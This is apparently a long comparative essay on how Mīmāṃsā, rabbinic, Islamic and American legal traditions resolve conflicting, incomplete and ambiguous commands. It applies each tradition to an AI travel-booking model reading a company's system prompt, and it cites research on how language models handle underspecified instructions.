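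### When the specific rule is older

The two rules conflict when a narrow command comes first and a broad one follows. In 1934 Congress gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1972 it banned racial discrimination in federal employment. Non-Native employees of the bureau argued that the ban had ended the preference. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). It saw no sign that Congress had meant to abolish the preference, and held that a general law does not normally displace a specific one, whichever came first.

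This presumption is sensible because someone who drafts a broad rule is usually thinking about the ordinary case, and may have forgotten or never known that a colleague wrote a special rule for an unusual one. The presumption gives way if the later drafter shows that he had the unusual case in mind. A drafter can also settle the matter in advance by marking the provision that is to prevail with a phrase such as "notwithstanding any other provision".

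It can be hard to tell which of two rules is more specific. In another case from 1976, an investor sued a Boston bank in New York. A nineteenth-century law required people to sue a national bank where it was established, while a 1934 law let them bring securities claims wherever the violation had occurred. The Court treated the banking law as the specific one, so the older law prevailed again. But the banking law covers a particular kind of defendant and the securities law a particular kind of claim, so a judge could have called either one specific. Brannon notes that Scalia and Garner use this case to illustrate the difficulty. The specificity rule gives a clear answer only if one command's scope falls entirely within the other's.

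If two provisions are equally general, were adopted together and cannot be reconciled, Scalia and Garner would give effect to neither. Brannon lists this canon on their authority and cites no case in which a court applied it, which suggests that judges nearly always find a way to avoid it. Śabara faced the same situation with the cup and let the priest choose.

### The third verse

The last of Rabbi Ishmael's thirteen rules concerns two verses that contradict each other until a third reconciles them. Sefaria's first example is again about events. In one verse God comes down on Mount Sinai, and in another he speaks to Israel from heaven. In the third, from Deuteronomy, the people hear God's voice from heaven and see his fire on earth, so each of the first two verses describes part of what happened.

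Rabbi Akiva applied the rule to two commands about the Passover offering, in a passage quoted in *חדש באתר* ("New on the site"), a page on the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham's website. Deuteronomy tells the Israelites to sacrifice from "flock and cattle", but a verse in Exodus limits the choice to sheep and goats. Akiva said both texts remain in force until a third verse decides between them. He found that verse a little later in Exodus, where Moses tells the elders to take animals from the flock and slaughter the Passover offering. That made two verses against one, so cattle could not be used.

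Ishmael disagreed, and thought that the verse in Deuteronomy referred to the ḥagigah, a separate festival offering that people brought at Passover and could take from the herd. Akiva used the third verse to decide which of the two to follow, while Ishmael gave each verse its own subject, much as the rabbis did with Moses and the cloud. Ishmael's solution has the advantage of explaining why Deuteronomy mentions cattle.

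Under the third-verse rule, the reader looks for more evidence in the text, but the rule has no provision for cases where there is none. It suits a long text that returns to the same subjects many times. A four-line system prompt is unlikely to contain a third passage that resolves the conflict.

### Wool fringes on a linen cloak

The Torah forbids wearing wool and linen together. The next verse commands people to put fringes on the corners of their garments, and a full set of fringes included a sky-blue thread that had to be wool. The two commands therefore conflicted for anyone with a linen cloak. The Talmud, a collection of rabbinic debate, discusses this conflict in a passage that Hadran's *Yevamot 4* gives in Hebrew and English. Because the two verses are adjacent, the rabbis inferred that the command to wear fringes overrides the ban on mixing wool and linen. From this they drew the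 general rule that a positive command overrides a prohibition.

Reish Lakish's advice to obey both commands if possible limits this rule considerably. A person who had no blue thread could put white linen fringes on a linen cloak without mixing wool and linen, so the rabbis did not let him use white wool. The law allowed the blue thread on linen, but according to Hadran's *When Do The Ends Justify The Means?* (2026), a collection of sources on the rule, the sages stopped people from using it, partly because dealers might sell thread dyed with indigo instead of the proper dye. The buyer would then break the ban without fulfilling the command.

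Other limits concern the strength of the prohibition. Blowing the ram's horn on the New Year is a positive command, yet nobody may climb a tree or clear away rubble on the festival to reach a horn. Working that day breaks both a prohibition and a positive command to rest, and one positive command does not outweigh both. Some prohibitions also carry the penalty of karet, being "cut off" from the people. The rabbis in Hadran's *Yevamot 5* looked for proof that a positive command overrides these too. Circumcision goes ahead on the Sabbath, as did the Passover lamb and the daily Temple offering, but the rabbis found something exceptional about each and refused to generalise from them.

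Some medieval commentators also denied the override to a person whose own negligence had caused the conflict. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Rabbi Yose allowed it only if the two commands stand next to each other in the Torah, as the commands about fringes and about mixing wool and linen do. Rabbi Jonah allowed it wherever the commands appear.

Later scholars offered different reasons for the rule. In the thirteenth century, Nahmanides wrote that a person obeys positive commands out of love and prohibitions out of fear, and that love is greater. He also had to explain why courts punished the breach of a prohibition more severely. Another medieval scholar, Hizkiyah ben Manoah, suggested that every positive command contains a hidden prohibition against neglecting it, and so outweighs a prohibition alone. The rabbis evidently had the rule before they agreed on a reason for it, and without a reason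 it is hard to know whether the rule should apply to any text other than the Torah.

The medieval commentators also distinguished an override from an exception. Nobody has to wear fringes at night, so if the command to wear them merely outweighs the ban on mixing wool and linen, the ban should return at sunset and the owner of the linen cloak should take it off. Rabbenu Tam, a twelfth-century French scholar, held that he may keep it on, because Scripture had permitted wool fringes on linen altogether. His reading resembles Śabara's exclusion because it implies that the ban never covered the fringes.

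### The master's words and the pupil's

In rabbinic law, a person's agent generally counts as the person himself. If a man appoints someone to betroth a woman on his behalf, the betrothal is his. Hadran's *Kiddushin 42* describes an exception. If a man sends someone out with something burning and it starts a fire, the carrier alone is liable, provided he is a competent adult. The Talmud explains that there is no agency for transgression, and asks whose words one should obey when the master's conflict with the pupil's. The master is God, who forbade the damage, and the pupil is the man who ordered it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira* explains that the agent should have listened to the master, so the wrong is his own.

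The maxim ranks commands by their source, as Marbury's case does, but the rabbis used it to decide who was to blame. They assumed the agent knew the ranking and could have acted on it. If the man sends the fire with a child, or anyone else the law considers incompetent, the maxim does not apply. A human court still cannot punish him, but he is liable "according to the laws of Heaven".

The hardest case is murder. Hadran's *Kiddushin 43* records a teaching that if someone tells his agent to kill a person, the killer is liable and the sender is exempt, so the order doesn't excuse the agent. Shammai the Elder disagreed about the sender. He cited the prophet Nathan's rebuke to King David, who had arranged for Uriah to die in battle: "Him you have slain with the sword of the children of Ammon." One of several explanations the Talmud considers is that Shammai meant only that the sender is liable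 before Heaven, but the Talmud then infers that the other side must also have held the sender responsible there to some degree.

The rabbis recognised exceptions to the maxim. Someone who has an agent use property dedicated to the Temple is himself liable for the misuse if the agent did as he was told. A thief is liable if his agent slaughters the stolen animal. The rabbis derived these exceptions from particular verses and declined to extend them to other offences.

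They applied the same ranking within the family. The Torah commands children to honour their parents, but a son must refuse if his father tells him to cook on the Sabbath, because both of them owe honour to God. The father's authority comes from the Torah, so he cannot use it to cancel another of the Torah's commands. A company that deploys an AI model is in a similar position if its authority over the model comes from the developer's rules.

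### A refund in French

The travel company's instruction to give refund terms in the customer's own language applies to only some of the replies covered by its instruction to answer in English. A Mīmāṃsā scholar and an American judge would therefore both follow the narrower instruction and give the French customer her terms in French. Any other reading would also make the refund instruction pointless, since English speakers would get their terms in English without it.

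Both would probably confine the French to the refund terms. If the customer asks about her luggage in the same message, the English line still applies to that part of the answer, so the reply would change language partway through. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that when Congress writes a broad rule without exceptions, courts apply it, and the company wrote no exception for luggage.

A rabbi might instead ask, as Reish Lakish would, whether the model can obey both lines. It can if "answer in English" does not mean "only in English". It could state the terms in French and repeat them in English. The reply would be longer, but both the customer and the company's English-speaking staff could read it. In this case the rabbinic approach seems at least as good as the other two, because the extra length is a small drawback and the model does not have to guess which line the company cares about more.

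The rabbinic preference for positive commands would be much less useful. It does not apply to the company's two lines, because both are positive. If the first line were "Do not use any language but English", the refund line would be the only positive command, and the customer would get her terms in French. If instead only the second line were changed, to "Do not give refund terms in a language foreign to the customer", the English line would be the positive one, and she would get them in English. The company would have wanted the same thing in both cases. People who write prompts switch between "do" and "do not" without much thought, so the rule would make the model's behaviour depend on a choice they had barely considered.

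Dates matter only if the company edits its prompt. The refund line comes second on the page, but that does not mean it was written later, as the Qur'an's verses on widows show. If the company wrote the refund line in March and added the English line in June, a judge who followed *Mancari* would still give the refund terms in French. He would give them in English if the June line read "From now on, answer everything in English, including refund questions".

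It also matters whether the refund line is an exception to the English line or a repeal of part of it. Suppose the company deletes the refund line. If it was an exception, the English line covers refunds again. But under a canon in Brannon's list, the end of a repealing law does not revive the law it repealed. So if the refund line was a repeal, the model would have no instruction about which language to use for refunds. Most companies would expect the English line to apply, so the exception reading fits prompts better.

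The specificity rule would fail if the company added "Answer corporate clients in English" and a corporate client wrote in French about a refund. One instruction applies to a kind of customer and the other to a kind of question, so neither is more specific. The banking and securities laws conflicted in the same way, since one applied to a kind of defendant and the other to a kind of claim. Rank would not settle the conflict, because the company wrote both instructions. It would settle it if the customer had asked the model to speak French throughout, since developers usually rank the company above the user. The maxim about the master and the pupil would support that ranking, though the rabbis used it for orders to sin, and a request for French is not one.

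The traditions differ most when two conflicting lines are exactly equal. Suppose the same prompt contained "Give refund terms in English" and "Give refund terms in the customer's own language". A Mīmāṃsā scholar would let the model choose either language but make it keep to that choice for the rest of the conversation. Reish Lakish would again have it use both. Ishmael would search the prompt for a third line to settle the conflict, perhaps one requiring that customers understand the terms they accept. A judge who followed Scalia and Garner would strike out both lines. The model would then follow the general line about English if the company had kept it, or otherwise choose a language without any instruction about refunds.

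## When a command leaves something out, what may the reader supply?

Striking out two conflicting lines leaves a gap, but most gaps exist because the author didn't think of something. "Book the cheapest flight" doesn't give the date, the limit on stopovers or the number of passengers. Every tradition let its readers supply some missing details, but the traditions disagreed about where readers may look for them. American judges often prefer to leave the gap unfilled.

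### Words from the next sentence

The reader may first look to the surrounding text for what is missing. Debnath takes two relevant Mīmāṃsā principles from the historian Surendranath Dasgupta. One lets the reader complete an unfinished sentence with suitable words from the sentences just before it. Under the other, the reader should not join sentences that already make sense separately. Suppose a customer writes, "I have a wedding in Lisbon on 14 May. Book the cheapest flight." The model may take the destination and the latest possible arrival from her first sentence. If she adds that her brother is flying business class, the model should not apply that to her booking, because her request is complete without it.

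Sometimes a text gives a clause only after the last of several ritual formulas that all need it. The reader then supplies the clause to each formula, a practice Keith calls extension (anuṣaṅga). The American canon that applies a closing phrase only to the last item of a list has the opposite effect. They differ probably because the earlier formulas are incomplete without the clause, whereas the items in a statutory list usually make sense on their own.

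### Copying a model rite

The Vedas describe some sacrifices in full and others only in outline. No priest could perform a rite from an outline, so Mīmāṃsā authors had him transfer the missing details (atideśa) from a fully described model. Lamers (2012), in *The Modification of Mantras in Vedic Rituals*, traces how Śālikanātha, who explained Prabhākara's works around 800 CE, handled such transfers. A derived rite has only one model, so the priest may not assemble it from convenient parts of several. Something must also connect the two rites. A command may do so outright, as Keith notes of the Iṣu offering, which follows the Śyena. A shared name can also do it, so the Māsāgnihotra follows the Agnihotra, the daily fire offering. Even then, a detail carries over only if it has the same function in the new rite. (For the order of the steps, the school had six separate grounds.)

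Some details don't fit the new rite when the priest transfers them. In one rite modelled on the new- and full-moon sacrifices, grains of gold replace the rice, so he omits the husking and washing. The Vājapeya uses wild rice, which he treats just as he would ordinary rice.

Wording caused more trouble because Mīmāṃsā authors held that a changed mantra is no longer a mantra, yet they changed mantras. At the new- and full-moon sacrifices, the sacrificer makes an offering "pleasing to Agni" with a formula that also mentions the gods Savitṛ and Pūṣan and the twin Aśvins. In the derived rite for the sun god Sūrya, he replaces Agni's name with Sūrya's but keeps the other names. Śālikanātha explained that Agni's name identifies who receives the offering, and the recipient has changed. The other gods receive nothing in either rite, and Śālikanātha took their names as praise that alludes to the sacrificer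 and his wife.

References to the sacrificer needed the same care, because some derived rites have several sacrificers. One formula mentions the long life the sacrificer hopes to gain. The priest makes "sacrificer" plural here, because each sacrificer wants a long life. Another formula invites the priests to eat and mentions the sacrificer's prosperity only to support the invitation, so the word stays singular. Making the word plural everywhere would get the second formula wrong. Lamers concludes that, despite its rules, the school had to rely on the ritual specialist's understanding of the text and the situation.

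A returning customer might write, "Same as last time, but to Lisbon." Her words link the new booking to the previous one, so the model may copy the aisle seat and the hand luggage, change the city, and drop the hotel transfer if she is staying with family. It should also check what purpose each detail served last time. If she chose a dawn departure to reach a morning meeting, that detail has no purpose on a trip to a wedding. If she had written only "book the cheapest flight", a Mīmāṃsā scholar would want some other link to the earlier booking before copying anything from it, a step that a booking system skips when it silently reuses old preferences.

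### The reward that everyone wants

At the Viśvajit sacrifice, the sacrificer gives away his wealth, but the Veda mentions no reward for it. Mīmāṃsā authors thought that every command to act must have a result, so they had to supply one. Jaimini's answer, quoted in *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, a fourteenth-century survey of Indian philosophies, was "Let that fruit be heaven, since it equally applies to all". Freschi (2013) explains in *postulating fruit for vedic injunction* that heaven here means enduring happiness. Everyone wants to be happy, whereas only some people want sons, cattle or rain.

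The maxim also covered the command to study the Veda, which has no stated result either. Vedānta Deśika, a later commentator, mentioned heaven as a possible result. But he also kept the reader closer to the text by drawing on Vedic passages in praise of recitation, where study satisfies the gods and the reciter's ancestors.

A default can also weaken a command by hiding a more obvious reason to follow it. In *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, one speaker uses the Viśvajit maxim to supply heaven as the missing reward for studying the Veda, and argues that a student therefore need only master its words, not understand them. Mīmāṃsā scholars could hardly accept this, since their whole discipline consisted of working out what the Veda means. Debnath reports their conclusion that a student should go on to discuss the text thoroughly with a learned teacher.

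The reasoning behind the maxim gives a useful test for what the travel company's model may supply, which is whether practically every customer would want it. Hardly anyone would change planes three times to save eleven euros, so the model has some basis for leaving out such flights. No date passes the test, because customers want to fly on different days.

### How many partridges?

A command can also leave out a number. At the horse sacrifice, the priests offer kapiñjalas, a kind of partridge, to the spring. The command uses the plural, "partridges", but doesn't specify how many. Sanskrit has a separate form for two, so its plural starts at three. Keith reports the maxim that three birds are enough unless something requires more. Stopping at three makes particular sense here because the Veda also forbids harming living beings, and a fourth bird would die for no stated reason.

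Mīmāṃsā authors did not always treat grammatical number as binding. Manu's law code forbids a Brahman to drink spirits, and someone suggested that this applied only to a single male Brahman drinking alone. The jurist Medhātithi replied with the maxim that in a general command the singular includes the plural and the masculine includes the feminine. The reader has to ask whether the number matters to the main duty. Freschi illustrates this with modern sentences in *Hermeneutic principles in Mīmāṃsā*. Someone who says "take your bag" does not mean that a person with two bags should leave one behind, but "take one pill per day" means exactly one.

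"Book the cheapest flight" is closer to the bag case than to the pill case. If the customer has said she is travelling with two children, the singular "flight" is no reason to buy only one seat. If she hasn't mentioned anyone else, the partridge maxim supports booking one seat and no return ticket, since anything more would spend money she hasn't agreed to spend.

### Must, now, and how often?

Muslim jurists treated the force of an imperative, whether it obliges or only recommends, as something the reader may have to supply. The majority took a bare imperative as an obligation. They cited a Qur'anic verse that warns those who go against the Prophet's command, and his remark that he would have commanded people to clean their teeth before every prayer had he not feared to burden them. Cleaning one's teeth was already recommended, so a command had to mean something stronger. Jurists attributed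 the view that an imperative only recommends to Abū Hāshim, a tenth-century theologian. On this view, an imperative shows that the speaker wants the act done, and people want many things that they don't insist on. Al-Ghazālī (d. 1111) preferred to suspend judgement until other evidence settled the matter, because Arabic speakers use the same form for obligations and recommendations.

They also disagreed about when a command must be obeyed. The tenth-century Ḥanafī jurist al-Karkhī required immediate obedience, while many Shāfiʿīs allowed delay as long as the person did not miss the chance altogether. Their best evidence was the pilgrimage to Mecca, which by their chronology the Prophet had put off for several years after it became a duty. Most jurists thought that one performance satisfies a bare command, but Abū Isḥāq al-Isfarāʾīnī (d. 1027) reportedly held that it requires repetition for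 life, as far as a person is able. Many jurists who required only one performance of a bare command accepted that a duty tied to a recurring event could recur with the event.

Most of these jurists would have the model book a flight once. Their dispute about timing is more relevant here, since fares can rise while the model waits and many tickets are not refundable. Al-Karkhī's view protects the customer from a higher price, and the Shāfiʿī view gives her time to notice a mistake.

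### Damage by an ox

The rabbis derived unstated rules by arguing from a lesser case to a greater one (kal va-chomer). The Mishnah, a law code from about 200 CE, records a dispute over how far such an argument can go. *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 2 Mishnah 5* presents the dispute with a commentary by Bartenura, a fifteenth-century Italian rabbi. The rabbis disagreed about what an owner owes when his ox, which has no record of goring, gores another animal on the victim's land. They agreed about what he owes in three related situations.

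| Damage | In a public place | On the victim's land |
|---|---|---|
| Eating or trampling | Nothing | Full damages |
| Goring by an ox with no record | Half damages | Disputed |

Rabbi Tarfon argued that the owner must pay in full. In a public place, the owner pays more for goring than for eating or trampling. On the victim's land, even eating and trampling require full damages, so Tarfon reasoned that goring should surely require no less. The Sages replied that a derived rule can be no stricter than its source, a limit known as dayyo ("it is enough"). Tarfon had derived his rule from goring in a public place, where the owner pays half damages, so the owner could owe no more than half on the victim's land.

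Tarfon then rebuilt the argument with trampling on the victim's land as its source. The owner pays in full for that, so the cap would still allow full payment for goring. The Sages gave the same answer, because Tarfon still needed the half payment in public to show that goring is the more serious kind of damage. The law follows the Sages, but Tarfon's reply shows a weakness in the cap, because its effect depends on which fact in an argument the reader treats as the source.

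Bartenura traces the cap to the story of Miriam in the Book of Numbers. If her father had spat in her face, she would have been in disgrace for seven days. An offence against God ought to mean fourteen, yet God has her shut out of the camp for only seven. Tarfon accepted the cap there, since the argument still established the seven days. In the ox's case, half damages were already law, so with a cap at half his argument would have established nothing new, but the Sages applied the cap anyway.

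Many rabbis also refused to punish anyone based on such an argument alone. Leviticus forbids a parent to give "of your seed" to Molech, a foreign god. A teacher in the Talmud exempted a parent who gave every child, because the verse covers giving only some of them, even though giving all might seem worse. Courts elsewhere have been just as wary of creating crimes by analogy.

The cap would suit a booking agent. Suppose the company's prompt included "Ask before adding a paid seat". If the model must ask before spending twelve euros, it should certainly ask before spending four hundred. But the seat instruction only requires the model to ask, so the argument doesn't entitle it to demand a signed form.

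### One text as the pattern for others

Another of the middot, binyan av, builds a general rule from a single passage. In Deuteronomy, "one witness" is not enough to convict a person. The rabbis asked why the verse needs the word "one" when "witness" is already singular. They concluded that "witness" elsewhere in the Torah means two witnesses unless a verse specifies one.

The rabbis could also build such a rule from several cases. *Tractate Bava Kamma* opens with four causes of damage: the ox, the pit, the "spoliator" (a term whose meaning the rabbis debated) and fire. Fire is not alive and a pit does not move, so neither life nor movement can be the reason for liability. All four tend to do damage, and in each case somebody was responsible for preventing it. The rabbis used these common features to extend liability to causes not on the list, such as a knife that an ordinary wind blows off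 the roof where someone left it.

Readers can easily overdo this kind of generalising. Under the eighth of Rabbi Ishmael's thirteen rules, a detail that the Torah gives for one member of a class applies to the whole class. Sion (1995), in *Judaic Logic*, gives the example of sorceresses, whom Exodus condemns to death without naming a method. Leviticus condemns mediums to death by stoning. The rabbis counted mediums as a kind of sorcerer, so they inferred stoning for all sorceresses. Sion finds this inference neither contradictory nor proven, and thinks it more natural to read the detail as specific to mediums.

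He has a point. If the company had written "For flights to Lisbon, book non-stop" in its prompt, Ishmael's eighth rule could extend that requirement to every flight. An American judge would be more likely to infer that the company had singled out Lisbon for a reason. The witness rule has a firmer basis, because the word "one" would otherwise add nothing.

### Leaving the gap alone

Under the omitted-case canon, as Scalia and Garner state it, a reader may add nothing to what a text "states or reasonably implies". The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1926 to a tax on theatre tickets. Georgine Iselin had the use of a box at New York's Metropolitan Opera House and sold tickets to it for some performances. Congress had taxed several kinds of ticket sale in careful detail, but hers matched none of them. The government wanted the Court to apply the tax anyway. Justice Brandeis thought Congress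 had probably overlooked such sales, but he refused to extend the tax to them, writing that "to supply omissions transcends the judicial function".

English judges were once much freer to supply what a statute left out. A fourteenth-century statute made the warden of the Fleet, a London prison, liable when debtors escaped. Judges extended it to gaolers it did not mention because the same reason applied to them. This practice was called the equity of the statute. The Swiss Civil Code still requires a judge who finds no applicable statute or custom to decide by the rule he would make as a legislator. The case for the American canon is that legislators may have left something out on purpose or because they could not agree on it, and that they can always amend the law.

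American courts do fill a gap when a law can hardly work otherwise. A civil rights act of 1871 set no deadline for bringing a claim, and in 1985 the Supreme Court told federal judges to borrow each state's deadline for personal injury suits. This is close to the Mīmāṃsā practice of filling in one rite's missing details from another. In 1990 Congress set a default four-year deadline for claims under future statutes that lacked their own. A company could also set defaults by adding one line to its prompt: "If the customer doesn't specify, assume one adult and at most one stop."

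Without that line, the omitted-case canon leaves the customer with her three stopovers, and it helps even less with the date. A judge can end a case by ruling that a tax does not apply, but the model's customer still needs a flight. Agency law helps more here because it gives an agent implied authority to do what the job requires.

### Asking the person

Readers of the Vedas had no one to ask what "partridges" meant. Muslims could question the Prophet during his lifetime, but their tradition preserved some doubts about doing so. In a report collected by Muslim ibn al-Ḥajjāj in the ninth century, the Prophet told a crowd that God had made the pilgrimage a duty. A man asked three times whether this meant every year. The Prophet answered that if he had said yes, it would have become a yearly duty, and they could not have managed it. The Qur'an also tells how Moses ordered the Israelites to slaughter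 a cow. They asked about its age, then its colour, then its kind, and each answer left them fewer cows to choose from. Commentators remarked that any cow would have satisfied the original command.

These stories depend on an author whose answer creates a new duty, whereas a customer who answers a question about dates only describes the trip she already wants. But a person who has left something open may be content with several outcomes, and a question can make her choose unnecessarily.

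Recent research suggests that AI models more often err in the other direction, by guessing too early. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received everything at once. They tended to guess the missing parts early, attempt a full answer, and then rely too heavily on that answer after the real details arrived. A reader who fills a gap with a default should be ready to replace it when the user supplies the missing detail.

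Models' defaults are also less stable than the Viśvajit maxim, under which every Mīmāṃsā scholar knew that the default reward was heaven. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined requirements that developers had left out of their prompts. Models met about 41% of these without instruction, but incomplete prompts were twice as likely to perform worse after a change of model or wording. A company that relies on a model's unstated defaults may not know what they are until an update changes them.

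When Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from software tasks, letting agents question a simulated user improved results by as much as 74% over working without questions. But the agents had trouble telling which tasks were incomplete. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, by contrast, the models seldom mentioned ambiguities that they could recognise. Developers would need to give the agents in the first study practice at finding gaps, and make the models in the second more willing to mention them.

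Choosing the right question is a further skill. Li, Kim and Wang built *QuestBench* (2025) from problems that each lacked one fact, and had models pick the question that would supply it. The best models of the time chose correctly in over 80% of the arithmetic problems but only 40% to 50% of the logic and planning problems. They could often solve a complete problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete version.

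The model should ask for the flight date, because neither the customer's words nor any wish common to most customers supplies it. For the number of stops, the model need only state an assumption, which she can correct when she replies with the date. One message would cover both: "Which day would you like to fly? I'll look for one seat with no more than one stop, unless you'd prefer the lowest fare whatever the route." If she has already given the date of the wedding, the model should instead ask how early she wants to arrive.

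## When the words allow two readings, how is one chosen?

The model has to work out whether the company's phrase "airlines, hotels and other providers" includes the airport bus by reading the phrase and the text around it. Asking the customer will not settle the question. American judges and the rabbis both had rules for lists like this one. Mīmāṃsā scholars ranked evidence, but designed the ranking for a slightly different problem.

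### Six kinds of evidence

The Vedas mention many formulas, utensils and small acts, and a priest had to know which rite each belonged to. Jaimini listed six kinds of evidence that can connect such an item to a rite, from strongest to weakest. The examples here are from Debnath.

| Evidence | What makes the connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement (śruti) | A word or case ending that assigns the item outright | "Sacrifice with rice", where the ending on "rice" makes it the means |
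| Capacity to signify (liṅga) | What the words of a formula can describe | "I cut grass, the seat of the gods" accompanies the cutting of grass |
| Syntactic connection (vākya) | Two words in one sentence | A sentence about a man "whose ladle is made of" palāśa wood ties that wood to the ladle |
| Context (prakaraṇa) | Two passages that each lack what the other has | A rite without a procedure takes in small offerings without a result |
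| Position (sthāna) | Matching places in two series | The first formula in one list goes with the first sacrifice in another |
| Name (samākhyā) | The derivation of a name | The hotṛ priest drinks from the "hotṛ's cup" |

The standard example of conflicting readings is a verse that praises the god Indra. Its words have the capacity to signify the worship of Indra. But one injunction tells the priest to worship the gārhapatya, a sacrificial fire, with the Indra verse, and the case ending on "gārhapatya" makes the fire the object of worship. The priest therefore recites Indra's verse to the fire. Bronkhorst (1997), in *Philosophy And Vedic Exegesis In Mimamsa*, explains that Śabara always preferred the "nearest" meaning. Here that is the fire, because the text states the command to worship it, while the reader would have to infer a command to worship Indra with this verse.

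According to a later commentator whom Debnath quotes, a reader who has only the verse must take four steps: understand its words, see that they concern Indra, infer a command to use them for Indra, and apply that command. A direct statement lets him skip the middle two. Debnath compares the two routes to a horseman and a man on foot sent to fetch the same object. By the time the walker arrives, the horseman has taken it. The comparison works only if there is a single object to fetch. Mīmāṃsā authors thought there was, because once a verse has a use, the reader has no reason to infer another.

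Lower in the ranking, context takes priority over position. The texts for a king's consecration prescribe a game of dice right next to the ceremony in which priests bathe him with sacred water. The bathing ceremony already has a full procedure, copied from a model rite, and needs nothing more. Debnath compares giving it the game to making a man want to marry when he has no wish for a bride. The game therefore belongs to the consecration as a whole, even though its position suggests that it is part of the bathing ceremony.

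Śabara's preference for short routes came partly from distrust of the reader. An opponent suggested that a reader could connect two passages across an intervening subject by deliberately recalling the earlier one. Śabara replied that the result would come from human understanding and no longer be Vedic. Bronkhorst links this to the school's denial that the Vedas had an author, since both exclude human thought from the text. A reader who does not share that belief still has some reason to prefer the shorter route, because a longer chain of inferences has more places to go wrong.

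The ranking is less convincing about headings. The formula "Be purified for the work of the gods" occurs in a section named after the sacrificial cake, which suggests that the priest should say it over the mortar and other tools for making the cake. But its place in the series of formulas matches the place of milking in the series of acts. Position outranks name, so he says it over the milk vessels. If the travel company puts "Always quote prices in euros" under the heading "Flights", and a customer asks about a hotel, the Mīmāṃsā ranking treats the heading as the weakest kind of evidence. The words cover any price, so the hotel price would be in euros too. American courts likewise hold that a heading cannot limit a text whose meaning is plain. But whoever wrote the line probably chose where to put it, and may have thought the heading made "for flights" unnecessary.

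### The chief of the Niṣādas

Śabara also used directness to choose between the meanings of a single word. He held that every word has one primary meaning, from which any others derive. *Yava*, for instance, can mean barley or long pepper. He concluded that barley was the primary meaning because a Vedic sentence describes yava plants as standing up happily where other plants wither. When usage was clear, he relied on it rather than etymology to find the primary meaning. The parts of *kuśala* suggest someone who cuts kuśa grass, but people who hear the word understand "skilful", so he took that as its meaning.

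Other ancient readers kept several meanings at once. *The Origins and Worldwide Significance of Judaic Hermeneutics* describes a Babylonian commentary on *agurru*, the word for a baked brick. The commentator split the word into parts and also found in it a man returning from a river ordeal and a pregnant woman. The rabbis split words in a similar way. The technique produces extra meanings, so it doesn't help someone who has to pick one.

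Śabara's best-known choice concerned a Vedic command that has a *niṣādasthapati* perform a certain sacrifice. A *sthapati* is a chief, and the Niṣādas were a people whom Vedic law excluded from its rites. The compound could mean a chief who is a Niṣāda, or a chief of the Niṣādas, who might himself be an Aryan and so entitled to sacrifice. The second reading would have avoided a conflict with the exclusion, but Śabara chose the first. The word *niṣāda* primarily means a Niṣāda, and inside the compound it has no ending that means "of". Reading it as "of the Niṣādas" needlessly gives it a secondary sense. The rite was therefore open to a Niṣāda chief, despite the general exclusion of his people.

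Suraj and Satuluri, in *A Mīmāṃsā-Based Framework for Disambiguating Compounds in Sanskrit*, propose a procedure for computers based on this case. The program would list every analysis of a compound that grammar permits, prefer one that needs no secondary meaning, and turn to the context if several remain. They do not test the procedure. Their account of the original case is also inconsistent. They first state that "chief of the Niṣādas" needs no secondary meaning and that the context counts against "chief who is a Niṣāda". They then classify compounds of the "of" type as needing a secondary meaning, and compounds like "blue lotus", where both parts describe one thing, as not needing one. Only the later classification gives the result that Bronkhorst reports from Śabara's commentary. A program that followed the earlier statement could bar a chief who is a Niṣāda from the rite, although Śabara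 admitted him.

The preference does not transfer easily to English. Śabara's reasoning would make "child psychologist" mean a psychologist who is a child. He could answer, as he did about *kuśala*, that English speakers understand the whole phrase directly, but then the reader has to know the usage before applying the rule. The rule is more useful for a phrase with no settled usage. If the travel company wrote "Do not name our airline partners", Śabara would take it to mean partners that are airlines, not firms that work with airlines, and most people would probably agree.

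A reader may use a secondary meaning only when the primary one is impossible, as in the Vedic sentence reporting that trees sat down for a sacrificial session. But according to Bronkhorst, the school ended up reading most of the Veda in a secondary sense.

### One animal, every cup

Sometimes it is unclear whether a detail in a command is part of the command. The singular is part of the command in "take one pill per day" but not in "take your bag". *Hermeneutic principles in Mīmāṃsā* states the general rule that a command includes only what is intended.

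Mīmāṃsā authors used two commands, "sacrifice with an animal" and "wipe the cup", to work out when a singular noun means only one. The sacrifice needs an offering, and the first command specifies it. Debnath notes that a single ending makes the animal the means of the sacrifice and also marks it as singular and masculine, so the priest offers one male animal. In the second case, the cups are already on the ritual ground as a result of other commands. The sentence mentions a cup only to identify what needs wiping, so the priest wipes them all.

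He does not wipe the goblets, though, because they are another kind of vessel, and the command was meant to limit the kind of vessel but not the number of cups. Śabara remarked that in ordinary life people wipe whatever needs wiping, even if no one mentioned it, but that in the Veda only the words show what to do.

This suggests a test that also explains the bag and the pill. If the command introduces a thing, its details probably count, but if the command refers to things that already exist, the number probably doesn't. "Offer a delayed customer a voucher" introduces a voucher, so the model should offer one. "Confirm the booking before taking payment" refers to whatever the customer has booked, so if she has three bookings, the model should confirm all three.

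### A fish among documents

American judges have a set of canons for interpreting a word by the words around it. In 2007 an officer measured the catch of John Yates, a Florida fisherman, and found dozens of red grouper below the legal length. Yates had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law, passed after a series of accounting scandals, that forbids destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. By most dictionary definitions, a fish is a tangible object.

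The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2015 by five votes to four. Justice Ginsburg, writing for four of the five, relied on the canon that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours (noscitur a sociis). Next to "record" and "document", she thought, a "tangible object" was something people use to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. She also looked at the whole text, as Brannon says judges of both schools tend to do. The section's heading referred to falsifying records, and Congress had passed another provision at the same time about tampering with objects, which would have been largely redundant if "tangible object" covered everything. Justice Kagan, dissenting, also relied on context, but gave more weight to the many other laws in which the phrase covers physical things of every kind. She argued that Congress had chosen broad words because it wanted a broad law.

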